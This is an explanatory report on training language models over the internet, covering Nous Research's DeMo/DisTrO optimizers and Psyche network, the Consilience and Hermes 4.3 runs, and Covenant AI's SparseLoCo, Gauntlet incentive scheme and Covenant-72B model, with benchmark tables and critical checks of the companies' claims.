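Nous Research, an AI company that began as an online collective, reduces bandwidth differently from Prime Intellect. Its peers exchange updates at every step, as they would in a data centre, but send only a small part of each one, whereas peers using DiLoCo exchange large updates rarely. The company calls its family of optimizers DisTrO and built a network, Psyche, to run them on machines in different places. Psyche's two main results are Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that peers pre-trained over the internet, and Hermes 4.3, which Nous Research post-trained twice, once over the internet and once in the conventional way.

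### How DeMo compresses an update

DisTrO grew out of DeMo (Decoupled Momentum Optimization), which Bowen Peng, Jeffrey Quesnelle and Diederik Kingma introduced in *DeMo* (2024). Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version of the paper, also titled *DeMo*, at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

Many optimizers keep a *momentum*, a running total of past gradients in which the older ones gradually fade. In ordinary data parallelism, the peers average their gradients first, so they all have the same momentum. With DeMo, each peer keeps its own momentum and shares only the strongest parts of it. One step goes like this:

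1. **Gradient.** Each peer computes a gradient *g* from its own share of the batch.
2. **Momentum.** It adds the gradient to its momentum: m ← βm + g. The number β is slightly below 1, so older gradients fade.
3. **Transform.** It cuts the momentum into blocks, typically of 64 × 64 entries, and applies a discrete cosine transform. This rewrites each block as a mixture of 4,096 fixed wave patterns, with one number for the strength of each pattern.
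4. **Select.** It keeps the *k* strongest patterns in each block and converts them back into ordinary entries, *q*.
5. **Subtract.** It removes what it is about to send from its momentum: m ← m − q.
6. **Exchange.** The peers send each other the *k* strengths with their positions, and combine them into a shared update, Q.
7. **Update.** Every peer changes the model: θ ← θ − ηQ, where η is the learning rate.

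Step 5 is a form of error feedback, because whatever a peer doesn't send stays in its momentum.

Suppose a block has only four entries and each peer sends one pattern. After step 2, a peer's momentum is (5, 3, 3, 5). The transform splits this into a flat pattern, (4, 4, 4, 4), and one that is high at the ends and low in the middle, (1, −1, −1, 1). The flat pattern is stronger, so the peer sends it and keeps (1, −1, −1, 1). If a second peer sends a flat pattern of (3, 3, 3, 3), the average is 3.5 everywhere. With a learning rate of 0.1, all four parameters fall by 0.35.

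In the next step, with β = 0.9, the first peer's leftover momentum shrinks to (0.9, −0.9, −0.9, 0.9). If the new gradient is (2, 0, 0, 2), the momentum becomes (2.9, −0.9, −0.9, 2.9), which splits into (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1.9, −1.9, −1.9, 1.9). The second pattern is now the stronger one, so the peer sends it, and the information it held back in the first step reaches the others one step late.

Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, which introduces Psyche, compares this to JPEG, the image format that uses the same transform. The comparison is helpful but slightly misleading, because JPEG relies on neighbouring pixels in a photo tending to be similar, which lets smooth waves capture most of the picture. Here the benefit seems to come from spreading each update over many parameters, not from any smoothness in the model. When Peng and colleagues replaced the waves with random patterns, the results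 were about as good, but sending the largest momentum entries without any transform was clearly worse. The cosine transform is more convenient than random patterns because the software doesn't have to generate new ones at every step.

### What DeMo saves and what it costs

Peng and colleagues trained models of 300 million and 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The larger run took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a hundredth as much as INTELLECT-1. These are its results with blocks of 4,096 entries:

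| Optimizer | Patterns sent per block | Upload per chip per step | Reduction in traffic | Final loss | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | – | 2,417 MB | – | 2.73 | 43 |
| DeMo | 32 | 110 MB | 22-fold | 2.63 | 48 |
| DeMo | 8 | 28 MB | 88-fold | 2.64 | 47 |
| DeMo | 1 | 3.4 MB | 702-fold | 2.76 | 41 |

Sending 8 numbers out of 4,096 cuts traffic by less than 512-fold because each number must be sent with its position. The traffic figures imply about 12 bytes for each pattern sent, compared with 2 bytes for each parameter in the ordinary exchange. Peng and colleagues' headline figure, a reduction of up to 85-fold, comes from the same setting in the smaller model.

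DeMo also reached a lower loss than AdamW at the two milder settings, which is surprising for a method that holds back most of each update. In a second test, Peng and colleagues trained the 300-million-parameter model for a shorter time and searched many settings to find the best ones for AdamW. With those settings, AdamW did better than DeMo for the same number of updates, so the AdamW runs in the table were probably not as good as they could have been. DeMo does seem to lose a little quality, but that is a worthwhile tradeoff where bandwidth is scarce.

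Downloads are a more serious limitation, because a peer uploads one small package per step but has to download one from every other peer. Peng and colleagues calculate that with 32 patterns per block and eight peers, uploads shrink 128-fold but downloads only 16-fold (ignoring the traffic for positions). By the same calculation, the reduction in downloads would disappear at 128 peers. Peng and colleagues say they designed DeMo mainly for a few data centres in different places, each acting as one large peer. That is a much narrower setting than the worldwide pool of spare machines that Nous Research describes in its announcements.

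DeMo therefore needs a constant connection, while DiLoCo needs only an occasional one. In a test with eight peers, Peng and colleagues found that DeMo gave lower perplexity than DiLoCo for a similar reduction in downloads. They tested only the 300-million-parameter model, though, and DeMo's lead might shrink with larger models, because Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo's disadvantage compared with ordinary training shrinks as models grow.

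In *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization*, Nedelkoski, Acker and colleagues propose combining the two ideas by compressing momentum as DeMo does but exchanging it only occasionally.

### How Psyche runs a model

Nous Research tested DisTrO publicly before launching Psyche. In 2024 it trained a 15-billion-parameter model for more than 11,000 steps on machines from Oracle, Crusoe and three other suppliers. According to Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*, the team added machines during the run, and individual machine failures did not affect training. The Psyche network launched on 14 May 2025, according to the company's release list.

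Psyche divides the work between a *coordinator* and the peers. The coordinator is a program on Solana, a public blockchain (a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain). It stores the list of participants, tracks the run's current stage and supplies the random numbers used to assign training data to peers. Peers send model updates directly to each other, not through the blockchain.

Machines behind firewalls are difficult to connect directly, so Psyche uses a networking system called Iroh. It makes two machines try to reach each other at the same moment, which opens a temporary path through both firewalls. This works about 90% of the time, and relay servers carry the traffic when it fails. Iroh identifies each machine by a cryptographic key instead of its internet address, so a machine keeps its identity when its address changes.

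The run proceeds in blocks of, for example, 500 steps, and peers join or leave between blocks. Training pauses briefly while new peers download the current model from Hugging Face or from other peers. If a peer stops responding during a block, the others report it. After enough reports, the coordinator removes the peer, and the others train on its share of the data. If too few peers remain, the run saves the model and waits. Owners can therefore withdraw their machines at short notice when they find a more profitable use for them.

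#### Hiding and shrinking the traffic

Nous Research made two changes to DeMo for Psyche. The first overlaps communication with computation. Peers send the update from step 0 while they compute step 1, and it takes effect in step 2. They don't have to wait for the network, but they always train on a slightly outdated model, much as INTELLECT-2's workers generated answers with an older copy.

Nous Research says the updates grow more slowly than the model, so it expects this to get easier with size. But in Peng and colleagues' measurements, DeMo's traffic grew almost in proportion to the model. With the same settings, it increased 3.7-fold from the smaller model to the larger one, while AdamW's increased 3.8-fold. Overlapping can still work for large models because they also take longer to compute.

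The other change is one-bit compression, in which a peer sends only each pattern's position and the sign of its strength, plus or minus. Nous Research found that the magnitude added almost no useful information, and that dropping it made updates more than three times smaller.

By a rough calculation, each peer training a 40-billion-parameter model at eight patterns per block would need to upload about 0.9 gigabytes per step, or 0.3 with one-bit compression. The one-bit upload would take 40 seconds on a 60 Mbps home connection, compared with about three hours for the full gradient at 16 bits per parameter. But with 24 peers, each would also have to download the other 23 peers' uploads at every step, about 7 gigabytes in total. That would take roughly 15 minutes at 60 Mbps and about a minute at 1 Gbps.

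When it announced Psyche, Nous Research claimed that DisTrO cut traffic 1,000- to 10,000-fold at every step. Peng and colleagues' figures support only the lower part of that range. For the 1-billion-parameter model, sending one pattern per block cut traffic about 700-fold, and one-bit compression would raise this to roughly 2,000-fold, with a small loss of quality. On the smaller model, the most extreme setting they tried would cut traffic more than 8,000-fold with one-bit compression, but loss at that setting was 3.16, compared with 2.98 for AdamW, not counting any increase from the compression.

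#### Who can join

LambdaClass, an engineering company that helps develop Psyche, promises in *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research* that people will be able to contribute with gaming PCs. DeMo can use less memory than AdamW, but every peer still has to hold the whole model. Consilience's parameters alone take up 80 gigabytes at 16 bits each, more than a gaming card can hold. Nous Research chose the model's size so that peers could train it on a single DGX server, which holds eight data-centre chips. A home computer could only help train a much smaller model.

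Psyche's test network was also limited to approved participants, though Nous Research planned to open it to everyone later. The main obstacle to opening it is checking participants' work. Some peers act as witnesses and confirm that others have shared their results, but this doesn't prove the results are correct. To check that, another peer has to repeat the work and compare the results.

The two results never match exactly because chips round numbers slightly differently and, with DisTrO, each peer's copy of the model differs slightly from the others. Nous Research therefore measures how similar the results are in three ways: how many of the chosen patterns they share, how far apart their values are in total, and at how many positions they differ. A similarity threshold that is too strict will reject honest peers, while a loose one could let an attacker push the model in a chosen direction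 through many small changes. When it launched the network, Nous Research described finding a practical solution as an open problem.

Nous Research later described its runs as coordinated by Solana "with no human intermediary", but this is true only of routine coordination. People at Nous Research still chose the model, data and optimizer, and in the test phase the company also screened the suppliers of computing power.

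### Consilience: a large plan and a weak model

Nous Research planned to pre-train Consilience on 20 trillion tokens, mostly web text in English (14 trillion) and other languages (4 trillion), plus about 1 trillion tokens of code. Training the 40-billion-parameter model on all of them would have taken 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 80 times as much as INTELLECT-1 and more than the 3.3 × 10²⁴ of DeepSeek-V3.

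The peers completed about 6% of the plan. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, tested a saved copy, or checkpoint, that had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, which corresponds to about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. They work on a rival project, but they tested a public checkpoint and put every model through the same procedure, without giving any worked examples first. LLaMA-2-7B, a small Meta model from a data centre, makes a useful comparison because it took less than a third as much computation:

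| Benchmark | Score from guessing | Consilience | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 24.2 | 41.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 31.1 | 45.1 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 25 | 55.8 | 73.8 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 25 | 35.2 | 44.2 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 63.7 | 76.2 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 50 | 57.0 | 69.4 |
| PIQA (everyday physical common sense) | 50 | 76.1 | 78.7 |

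Consilience's MMLU score is no better than guessing, but its PIQA and HellaSwag scores show that it learned a good deal about ordinary language and everyday situations. The smaller LLaMA model and INTELLECT-1 both did better on every test. INTELLECT-1 used about a fifth as much computation as Consilience.

#### Why the run stopped

The Consilience run appears to have ended in August 2025, although Lidin and colleagues called it "ongoing" in March 2026. On Hugging Face, the Psyche Foundation lists three sets of trained parameters for the 40-billion-parameter model, last updated on 15 May, 1 August and 14 August 2025. The project's later uploads are all models of about 4 billion parameters.

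Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* explains the change. The company described Consilience as a milestone that showed a model of this size could be trained over the internet, and said it was now moving "from provability to performance". It planned to train several models in parallel, starting with small experiments to find a better mix of training data. The names of the 4-billion-parameter models match the datasets on its list. The new plan did not include training Consilience on the remaining 18.8 trillion tokens, though Nous Research did not describe the run as failed or cancelled.

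Slow training was probably another reason, although the company doesn't mention it. Psyche launched on 14 May, and the checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested dates from 14 August. If the peers trained on 1.2 trillion tokens in those three months, they averaged about 150,000 tokens per second. At that speed, 20 trillion tokens would have taken more than four years. Nous Research would have needed far more machines to finish while the model was still useful, and every extra peer would have added to the downloads.

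#### Why the scores were so low

Stopping early is the most obvious explanation, but it can't be the only one. Consilience was at the beginning of a very long schedule, and a model usually improves noticeably when developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training. However, LLM360 trained K2, a 65-billion-parameter model, in a data centre on only slightly more text (1.4 trillion tokens), and K2 scored 65.5 on MMLU in the same tests.

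The training data must have made a difference too. Nous Research used broad web text instead of datasets that raise benchmark scores, because it wanted the model to represent human writing as a whole. It also planned to release a first version without *annealing*, a final stage of training on better data that makes a model more usable and improves its test results. The company's next experiments used educational web pages, PDFs, and specialised code and maths datasets, which suggests it also saw the data as a weakness.

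Data choices explain Consilience's MMLU score better than its HellaSwag score, which depends less on academic knowledge but was still 12 points below that of a much smaller model. DisTrO itself may therefore have slowed the learning, through its compression, its delayed updates or a software fault. Peng and colleagues had tested DeMo only on models of up to 1 billion parameters. Separating these possible causes would take a second 40-billion-parameter run in a data centre with the same data, which Nous Research has not published.

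Consilience is therefore good evidence that peers can keep a 40-billion-parameter model training over the internet for weeks or months, but it isn't evidence that they can produce a competitive model this way.

### Hermes 4.3: the same model trained twice

Hermes 4.3 comes much closer to a controlled comparison. It is a post-trained version of Seed-OSS-36B, an open base model with 36 billion parameters from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes two versions, which started from the same base:

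| | Conventional version | Psyche version |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | AdamW | DisTrO |
| How the chips share the model | Each chip stores a slice of the parameters and fetches the rest when needed | The chips split each layer's calculations |
| Location | Centralised | 24 Psyche nodes in data centres, connected over the open internet |

The Psyche run was stable and averaged 144,000 tokens per second. Nous Research says the exchange of updates always finished while the chips were busy with the next step, so training was as fast as it would have been in one place. In the company's own tests, the Psyche version scored higher than the conventional one on a set of benchmarks, as in its earlier comparisons.

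This is the best available evidence that training over the internet doesn't have to make a model worse, because the base model was the same and the developer was trying to produce a model for real use. But the Psyche version also used a different optimizer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance. DisTrO may simply have suited this task better than AdamW with the settings Nous Research chose, in which case it would have done just as well in a single data centre. The result still supports using Psyche for this kind of job.

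The nodes were also in data centres, so the run provides little evidence about training on home computers or over home connections. Post-training is also an easier test than pre-training. Seed-OSS-36B already had most of its knowledge and skills before Nous Research began, so an inefficient optimizer would do less damage than it could when training a model from random parameters. The good result for Hermes 4.3 therefore doesn't rule out DisTrO as a cause of Consilience's low scores.

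Nous Research did both the training and the testing, and it has a commercial interest in Psyche. However, it published its test answers and scores, along with the conventional version of the model, which makes its results easier to check.

### Psyche in 2026

Nous Research does not appear to have announced a new Psyche-trained model in 2026. Its list of releases, whose newest entry is a software agent from 25 February 2026, describes only Hermes 4.3 as trained on the network. The entries for the two models listed above it, a 14-billion-parameter model for competitive programming and a 30-billion-parameter model for mathematics, do not mention Psyche. Discussions on the company's public forum continue into January 2026, but the last one about Psyche's plans dates from October 2025. Psyche can host runs that never become products, so smaller experiments may have continued unannounced.

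Other researchers have since built on DeMo. *FlexDeMo* (2025), for example, adapts it to models too large for a single chip by splitting the model among several chips and changing how they exchange gradients. This is not an independent check of Nous Research's own runs, and no outside group seems to have repeated the Hermes 4.3 comparison or trained a model of Consilience's size with DeMo. Retesting the two Hermes models would be much cheaper than either, because anyone can download both versions and run the same benchmarks on them.

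## Covenant-72B, trained by peers nobody had to approve

Covenant AI let anyone join the training of Covenant-72B, whereas Prime Intellect and Nous Research chose the peers that pre-trained INTELLECT-1 and Consilience. Peers trained the 72-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. In their March 2026 technical report, Lidin and colleagues called it the largest pre-training run of its kind.

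Covenant AI began under the name Templar and ran the training on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in its own tokens for AI-related work. The run started on 12 September 2025, according to Covenant AI's progress report, *Checkpoint-One*. It relied on two inventions: SparseLoCo, which shrinks what the peers send each other, and Gauntlet, which determines whose updates enter the model and how much each peer earns. Covenant AI's founder has since left Bittensor, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026).

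### SparseLoCo: DiLoCo with much smaller messages

SparseLoCo, which Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, introduced, combines DiLoCo's infrequent exchanges with heavy compression. In Covenant-72B, one round for peer *r* went like this:

1. **Inner steps.** As in DiLoCo, the peer trains alone from the shared parameters θ, here for 30 steps, and ends at θᵣ. Its pseudo-gradient is Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ.
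2. **Add the leftovers.** It adds whatever it held back in earlier rounds, eᵣ, after shrinking it by 5%: aᵣ = 0.95eᵣ + Δᵣ.
3. **Select and round.** It cuts aᵣ into blocks of 4,096 values, keeps the 64 largest in each block (ignoring their signs) and rounds those to 2 bits: Δ̂ᵣ = Q(Top-64(aᵣ)).
4. **Save the rest.** It stores what it is not sending, including the rounding errors: eᵣ ← aᵣ − Δ̂ᵣ.
5. **Outer step.** The peers download each other's compressed updates, and each one computes the same new model: θ ← θ − α × (1/R) Σ Δ̂ᵣ. Here R is the number of peers, and α was 1 for most of the run.

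The rounding in step 3 works as it did for INTELLECT-1, but with four buckets instead of 256. Steps 2 and 4 are error feedback, as in DeMo, so a value too small to send in one round can build up and be sent in a later one.

#### How much smaller the messages are

The compression follows from the size of one block:

- Uncompressed, a block takes 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits.
- Compressed, each of the 64 values needs 2 bits for its size and 12 bits for its position, because 12 bits can label 4,096 places. That makes 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits.
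- 131,072 / 896 ≈ 146, so the message is 146 times smaller.

Positions take up six times as much space as the values. A more efficient encoding could in theory reduce them to about 7.4 bits each, but Lidin and colleagues found that getting close to this limit slowed the software too much.

The peers also exchange updates only once every 30 steps, so each peer uploads about 4,400 times less than if it sent a full 32-bit gradient at every step. For INTELLECT-1, the reduction was 400 times. One compressed update for the whole model is about 2 gigabytes, a fifth of what an INTELLECT-1 peer sent for a model one-seventh the size.

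Downloads shrink much less because, as with DeMo, each peer has to fetch every other peer's updates, about 38 gigabytes per round with 20 peers.

#### Why it can discard so much

DiLoCo depends on the momentum in its outer step, and adding compression without changing anything else works badly. Sarfi and colleagues suspect that the momentum keeps repeating the few large values that get through compression, until they dominate later updates. SparseLoCo replaces this momentum with the leftovers, since they also carry information from earlier rounds into later ones.

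An experiment with a 512-million-parameter model supports this explanation. DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.76 with momentum and 2.87 without it. When each peer kept its own momentum and removed the largest quarter of the entries after every exchange, the loss was still 2.76. Momentum therefore still helps after its largest entries are removed, and SparseLoCo likewise removes the largest entries from a peer's leftovers each time the peer sends an update.

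Sarfi and colleagues then compared the methods on the same model, using eight peers and 10 billion tokens. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo took 15 inner steps per round:

| Method | Number of exchanges | Size of each update | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW with data parallelism | 2,445 | 1,020 MB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 163 | 512 MB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 2,445 | 10 MB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, 128 values per block | 163 | 17 MB | 2.70 |
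| SparseLoCo, 32 values per block | 163 | 5 MB | 2.79 |

At its better setting, SparseLoCo nearly matched ordinary training. Rounding values to 2 bits did not measurably raise the loss, but rounding to 1 bit ruined the model, with a loss of 4.79. Choosing values at random instead of by size raised the loss from 2.70 to 2.98. At 2 billion parameters, SparseLoCo's loss of 2.36 was slightly better than DiLoCo's 2.37 and close to AdamW's 2.34, though at that size the peers sent 256 values per block.

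Covenant-72B sent 64 values per block, which is heavier compression than the best settings in these tests. With 16 peers and 50 inner steps, sending 64 values per block gave a loss of 2.92, worse than DiLoCo's 2.87, while sending 256 gave 2.82. With 15 inner steps, sending 64 values did about as well as DiLoCo. Covenant-72B used 30 inner steps, between these two cases, so the team probably gave up some quality to keep the messages small.

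### Gauntlet: paying peers for updates that help

Nous Research tried to confirm that each Psyche peer had done its assigned calculation, but results from honest peers never match exactly. Gauntlet avoids this problem by measuring whether an update improves the model. Peers can therefore change their software or use faster hardware, and they earn more if the changes help.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, tested Gauntlet on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, using DeMo to compress the updates. Covenant AI later adapted it for Covenant-72B. A participant called a *validator* tries out a peer's update Δ on a small sample of text D:

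LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − sΔ, D)

L is the loss and *s* is a small step size. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the peer scores 0.002. An update that makes the model worse gets a negative score. Testing every peer in every round would take too much computation, so the validator tests a few at random (five per round in the 2025 run). Scores also vary a lot from round to round, so the validator ranks the peers it has just tested and uses their order to adjust each one's long-term rating, much as a chess rating changes after each game.

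#### Catching copies and outsized updates

All the peers can read each other's updates, so a lazy one could copy somebody else's and collect the payment. To catch this, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own text to train on. The validator measures how much the update helps on that text and on a random sample, and keeps a running score:

μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × sign(LossScore on assigned text − LossScore on random text)

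The number γ sets how slowly old results fade. An honest peer's update usually helps most on the text it came from, so μ rises towards 1. A copied update has no special connection to the copier's assigned text, so the plus and minus signs roughly cancel and μ stays near 0. A peer's final score is μ times its rating, so copying earns almost nothing.

The validator also runs quick checks on many more peers. In the 2025 run, it checked whether each update arrived on time and in the right format, and compared a few of the peer's parameters with its own to see whether the peer had fallen behind. Each failure cut μ by a quarter.

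A peer could do more damage by sending an update a thousand times too large. Covenant-72B's software scaled each update relative to the median size so that no single peer could dominate the average.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that these defences have gaps. Gauntlet cannot stop harmful behaviour that the scores miss, and a bad update can enter the model once before the peer's rating falls. Scaling limits the size of an update but not its direction. In principle, a peer could submit an update that lowers the average loss and also teaches the model something harmful.

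#### How the payment works

The validator posts the peers' scores on the Bittensor blockchain, which pays peers in tokens based on those scores. In the 2025 version, the payment formula subtracted the lowest score from every score and squared the results, so a peer with twice as much left after the subtraction would earn four times as much. This encouraged owners to combine their chips into one strong peer instead of registering many weak ones.

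Nobody knows exactly how much text Covenant-72B trained on, because Covenant AI sees only the updates peers send. It estimates the total from the number of peers, their expected batch size and the rate of failed uploads. When it notices that peers have become faster, it shortens the computing time per round.

### What the team still controlled

Anyone could supply computing power, but three parts of the system remained central:

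- **The validator.** Bittensor can combine the scores of several validators. In Gauntlet's 2025 version, however, the one with the most tokens at stake chose the peers whose updates counted. That validator also kept the saved copies of the model that new peers needed. During the Covenant-72B run it sometimes ran out of memory, which could leave peers out of step with each other.
- **The storage service.** Peers never connected to each other directly. Each one uploaded its updates to its own storage space at Cloudflare, a large internet company, and posted the access details on the blockchain. This avoided trouble with firewalls and gave every update a reliable timestamp, but it also meant that the run depended on one company.
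- **The recipe.** The core team chose the model, the data, the optimizer and the training schedule, and it changed the schedule during the run. When fewer peers than expected took part, it held the learning rate steady for 13,500 inner steps so that training could last longer. When progress later slowed, it cut the outer step from 1 to 0.65.

### Who took part, and with what machines

Gauntlet combined at most 20 updates per round. Lidin and colleagues report that it used an average of 16.9 per round, while an average of 24.4 peers submitted updates. Some of the unused updates had failed the checks, but the team also wanted a few spare peers so that a replacement was always ready when one dropped out.

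At least 70 different peer IDs contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because an ID can pass from one owner to another. But one owner can register several IDs, so the number of people or companies could be smaller. Nobody had to identify themselves to join, and the blockchain records alone cannot show how many people or companies took part.

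Some coverage gave the impression that the contributors were people with home computers. Noda (2026), on the blog of the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz, described 70 contributors with "commodity GPUs and regular home internet connections". Another Noda post, *Bittensor's DeepSeek Moment* (2026), reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had compared the project to Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins.

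The team expected each peer to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which are made for data centres, and some peers had more. An average of 16.9 peers contributed at a time, so at least 135 of these chips were working at once on average. A home computer could not have held the model, because training 72.7 billion parameters with AdamW takes about 1,160 gigabytes of memory at the standard 16 bytes per parameter. The leaner set-up that takes 10 bytes leaves out the gradients and a 32-bit copy of the parameters. SparseLoCo's leftovers need still more memory, so each peer moved them off the chips while it was computing.

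#### What kind of internet connection a peer needed

Each round had 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing, compared with 83% for INTELLECT-1's global runs. Early in the run, Covenant AI reported a similar split, with communication taking 6% of the time.

Lidin and colleagues say that peers achieved this with no more than 500 megabits per second (Mbps) for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads. Those speeds are too slow for messages of this size. Uploading 2 gigabytes at 110 Mbps takes almost two and a half minutes, and downloading 38 gigabytes at 500 Mbps takes about ten. Finishing the downloads in 70 seconds would require more than 4 gigabits per second. The numbers would roughly agree if the speeds were in mega*bytes* per second, which are eight times larger, but that is only a guess.

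Either way, a home connection would have struggled. At a typical 60 Mbps, the upload alone would have taken over four minutes.

### How good the model is

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models of similar size from data centres, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and LLM360's K2. They gave every model the same tests, without worked examples:

| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
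| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Total FLOP (6 × parameters × tokens) | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B scored higher than K2 on three of the seven tests and higher than LLaMA-2-70B on two. It lost most clearly on OpenBookQA, where even the small LLaMA-2-7B scored slightly higher, at 44.2. It scored far higher on MMLU than the earlier internet-trained models INTELLECT-1 (32.7) and Consilience (24.2).

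The model's lead on MMLU came from the final stage of training, called annealing. Before that stage, the peers had trained it on ordinary web text, and it scored 62.5, below both data-centre models. They then trained it on 14 billion tokens of selected material, including instructions, code and maths, and its score rose to 67.1. Its scores on HellaSwag and PIQA fell slightly.

Lidin and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't fully controlled, because the models differ in data, tokenizers and training recipes as well as where they were trained. They think data and recipes explain most of the lower scores, but the tests can't confirm this. The differences could also have helped Covenant-72B. It was trained on DCLM, a web text collection published a year after LLaMA-2, and better data could hide some damage from the compression. Training a second 72-billion-parameter model on the same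 data in a data centre would settle the question, but Sarfi and colleagues considered that too expensive.

The results do rule out the kind of large quality loss that might have affected Consilience, because the peers produced a model of roughly the same standard as K2 with slightly less computation. But that standard was already old. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark described Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024, and still a long way from the frontier.

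#### The chat version

The team also made a chat version by fine-tuning the model on another 14.8 billion tokens. It did this outside the network, so the results depend on the team's fine-tuning as well as on the distributed run:

| Benchmark | Covenant-72B-Chat | K2-Chat | LLaMA-2-70B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.7 | 45.5 | 40.7 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 26.3 | 19.1 | 10.7 |
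| GSM8K (school maths) | 63.9 | 79.0 | 52.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 40.9 | 45.4 | 35.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 55.0 | 69.8 | 63.2 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 39.7 | 46.6 | 48.7 |

It followed instructions much better than the other two, but was clearly weaker on both sets of reasoning problems.

### How fast the network trained

The batch size and the timings give the run's actual speed:

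1. In each inner step, a peer processes 192 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 393,000 tokens.
2. Over 30 inner steps, an average of 16.9 peers process about 199 million tokens.
3. This takes 6 × 72.7 billion × 199 million ≈ 8.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.
4. A round lasts 20 minutes and 70 seconds, or 1,270 seconds, so the speed is about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

The true average was probably a little lower. At 199 million tokens per round, the run's 6,190 rounds would total 1.23 trillion tokens, more than the reported 1.1 trillion. Failed uploads could explain the difference. The rounds would also have taken 91 days without interruptions, but Epoch AI described the run as still under way in late December 2025, about 108 days after it began.

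Epoch AI gives a much higher figure for the network, an "effective throughput" of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, but doesn't show how it got that number. Covenant-72B cannot have trained at that speed, because the whole run would then have taken about six days.

The figure may describe the hardware's theoretical peak. Sarfi and colleagues put the peak speed of a B200 chip at 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Multiplying that by eight chips per peer and 25 peers, close to the average number submitting updates, gives exactly 9 × 10¹⁷. But the match could be a coincidence, and "effective" would be an odd word for a theoretical peak. For the run itself, 7 × 10¹⁶ is the better figure, and using it would make the gap between the network and a frontier data centre about thirteen times larger than in Epoch AI's comparison.

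## Teutonic-I, a model improved by competing strangers

Covenant AI left Bittensor on 9 April 2026, a month after publishing its report on Covenant-72B. Within days, one of Bittensor's founders had replaced its training system with a contest in which strangers compete to improve a model without combining their updates. The contest produced Teutonic-I, which has 8.6 billion parameters and, by its makers' figures, scores higher than Covenant-72B. But the makers have not identified the parameters the contest started from, which may have come from a model that a large company had already trained.

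### Why Covenant AI left

Bittensor consists of *subnets*, separate projects that pay participants in newly issued tokens. Covenant AI ran three of them, including subnet 3, where it trained Covenant-72B. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of secretly keeping control of the network. Dare said Steeves had stopped token payments to Covenant AI's subnets, removed the team's power to moderate its own channels and declared its infrastructure obsolete. He also accused Steeves of selling tokens during disputes to pressure the team.

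Steeves disputed each claim the next day, according to The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder*. He said he had no power to suspend payments on his own and that Dare had shut down the channels himself. He admitted selling some of Covenant AI's subnet tokens, but said the subnets weren't running and the sales came to less than 1% of his investment. A community member accused Dare of dumping a large holding of tokens as he left. BlockEden.xyz reported that sale as fact, but The Defiant noted that nobody had independently verified it. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* noted that Dare's accusations hadn't been independently verified either.

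Dare's general complaint has better support than his specific ones. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* explains that only a small group, the Triumvirate, can upgrade the blockchain, and that a single foundation runs the computers that maintain it. In his June 2026 roadmap, Steeves aims for full decentralisation around December 2027. None of this proves that Steeves controls the Triumvirate or that he punished Covenant AI.

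BlockEden.xyz also reported that community members restarted all three subnets from public code without a central operator. No established news outlet appears to have confirmed this, and it poorly describes what happened on subnet 3. According to *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*, a post on the strongly pro-Bittensor blog TAO Daily, Steeves rebuilt that subnet from scratch, renamed it Teutonic and, on 13 April, launched the new contest in place of Covenant AI's way of training.

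### How the contest works

Steeves said he wrote the original version of Covenant AI's mechanism, and that it was too limited because it forced everyone to use the same hardware. The hardware claim is an exaggeration, since Lidin and colleagues wanted Gauntlet to reward peers for improving their hardware and software. But Covenant-72B's peers did have to follow one recipe and keep pace with each other, while Teutonic's participants, called miners, do neither.

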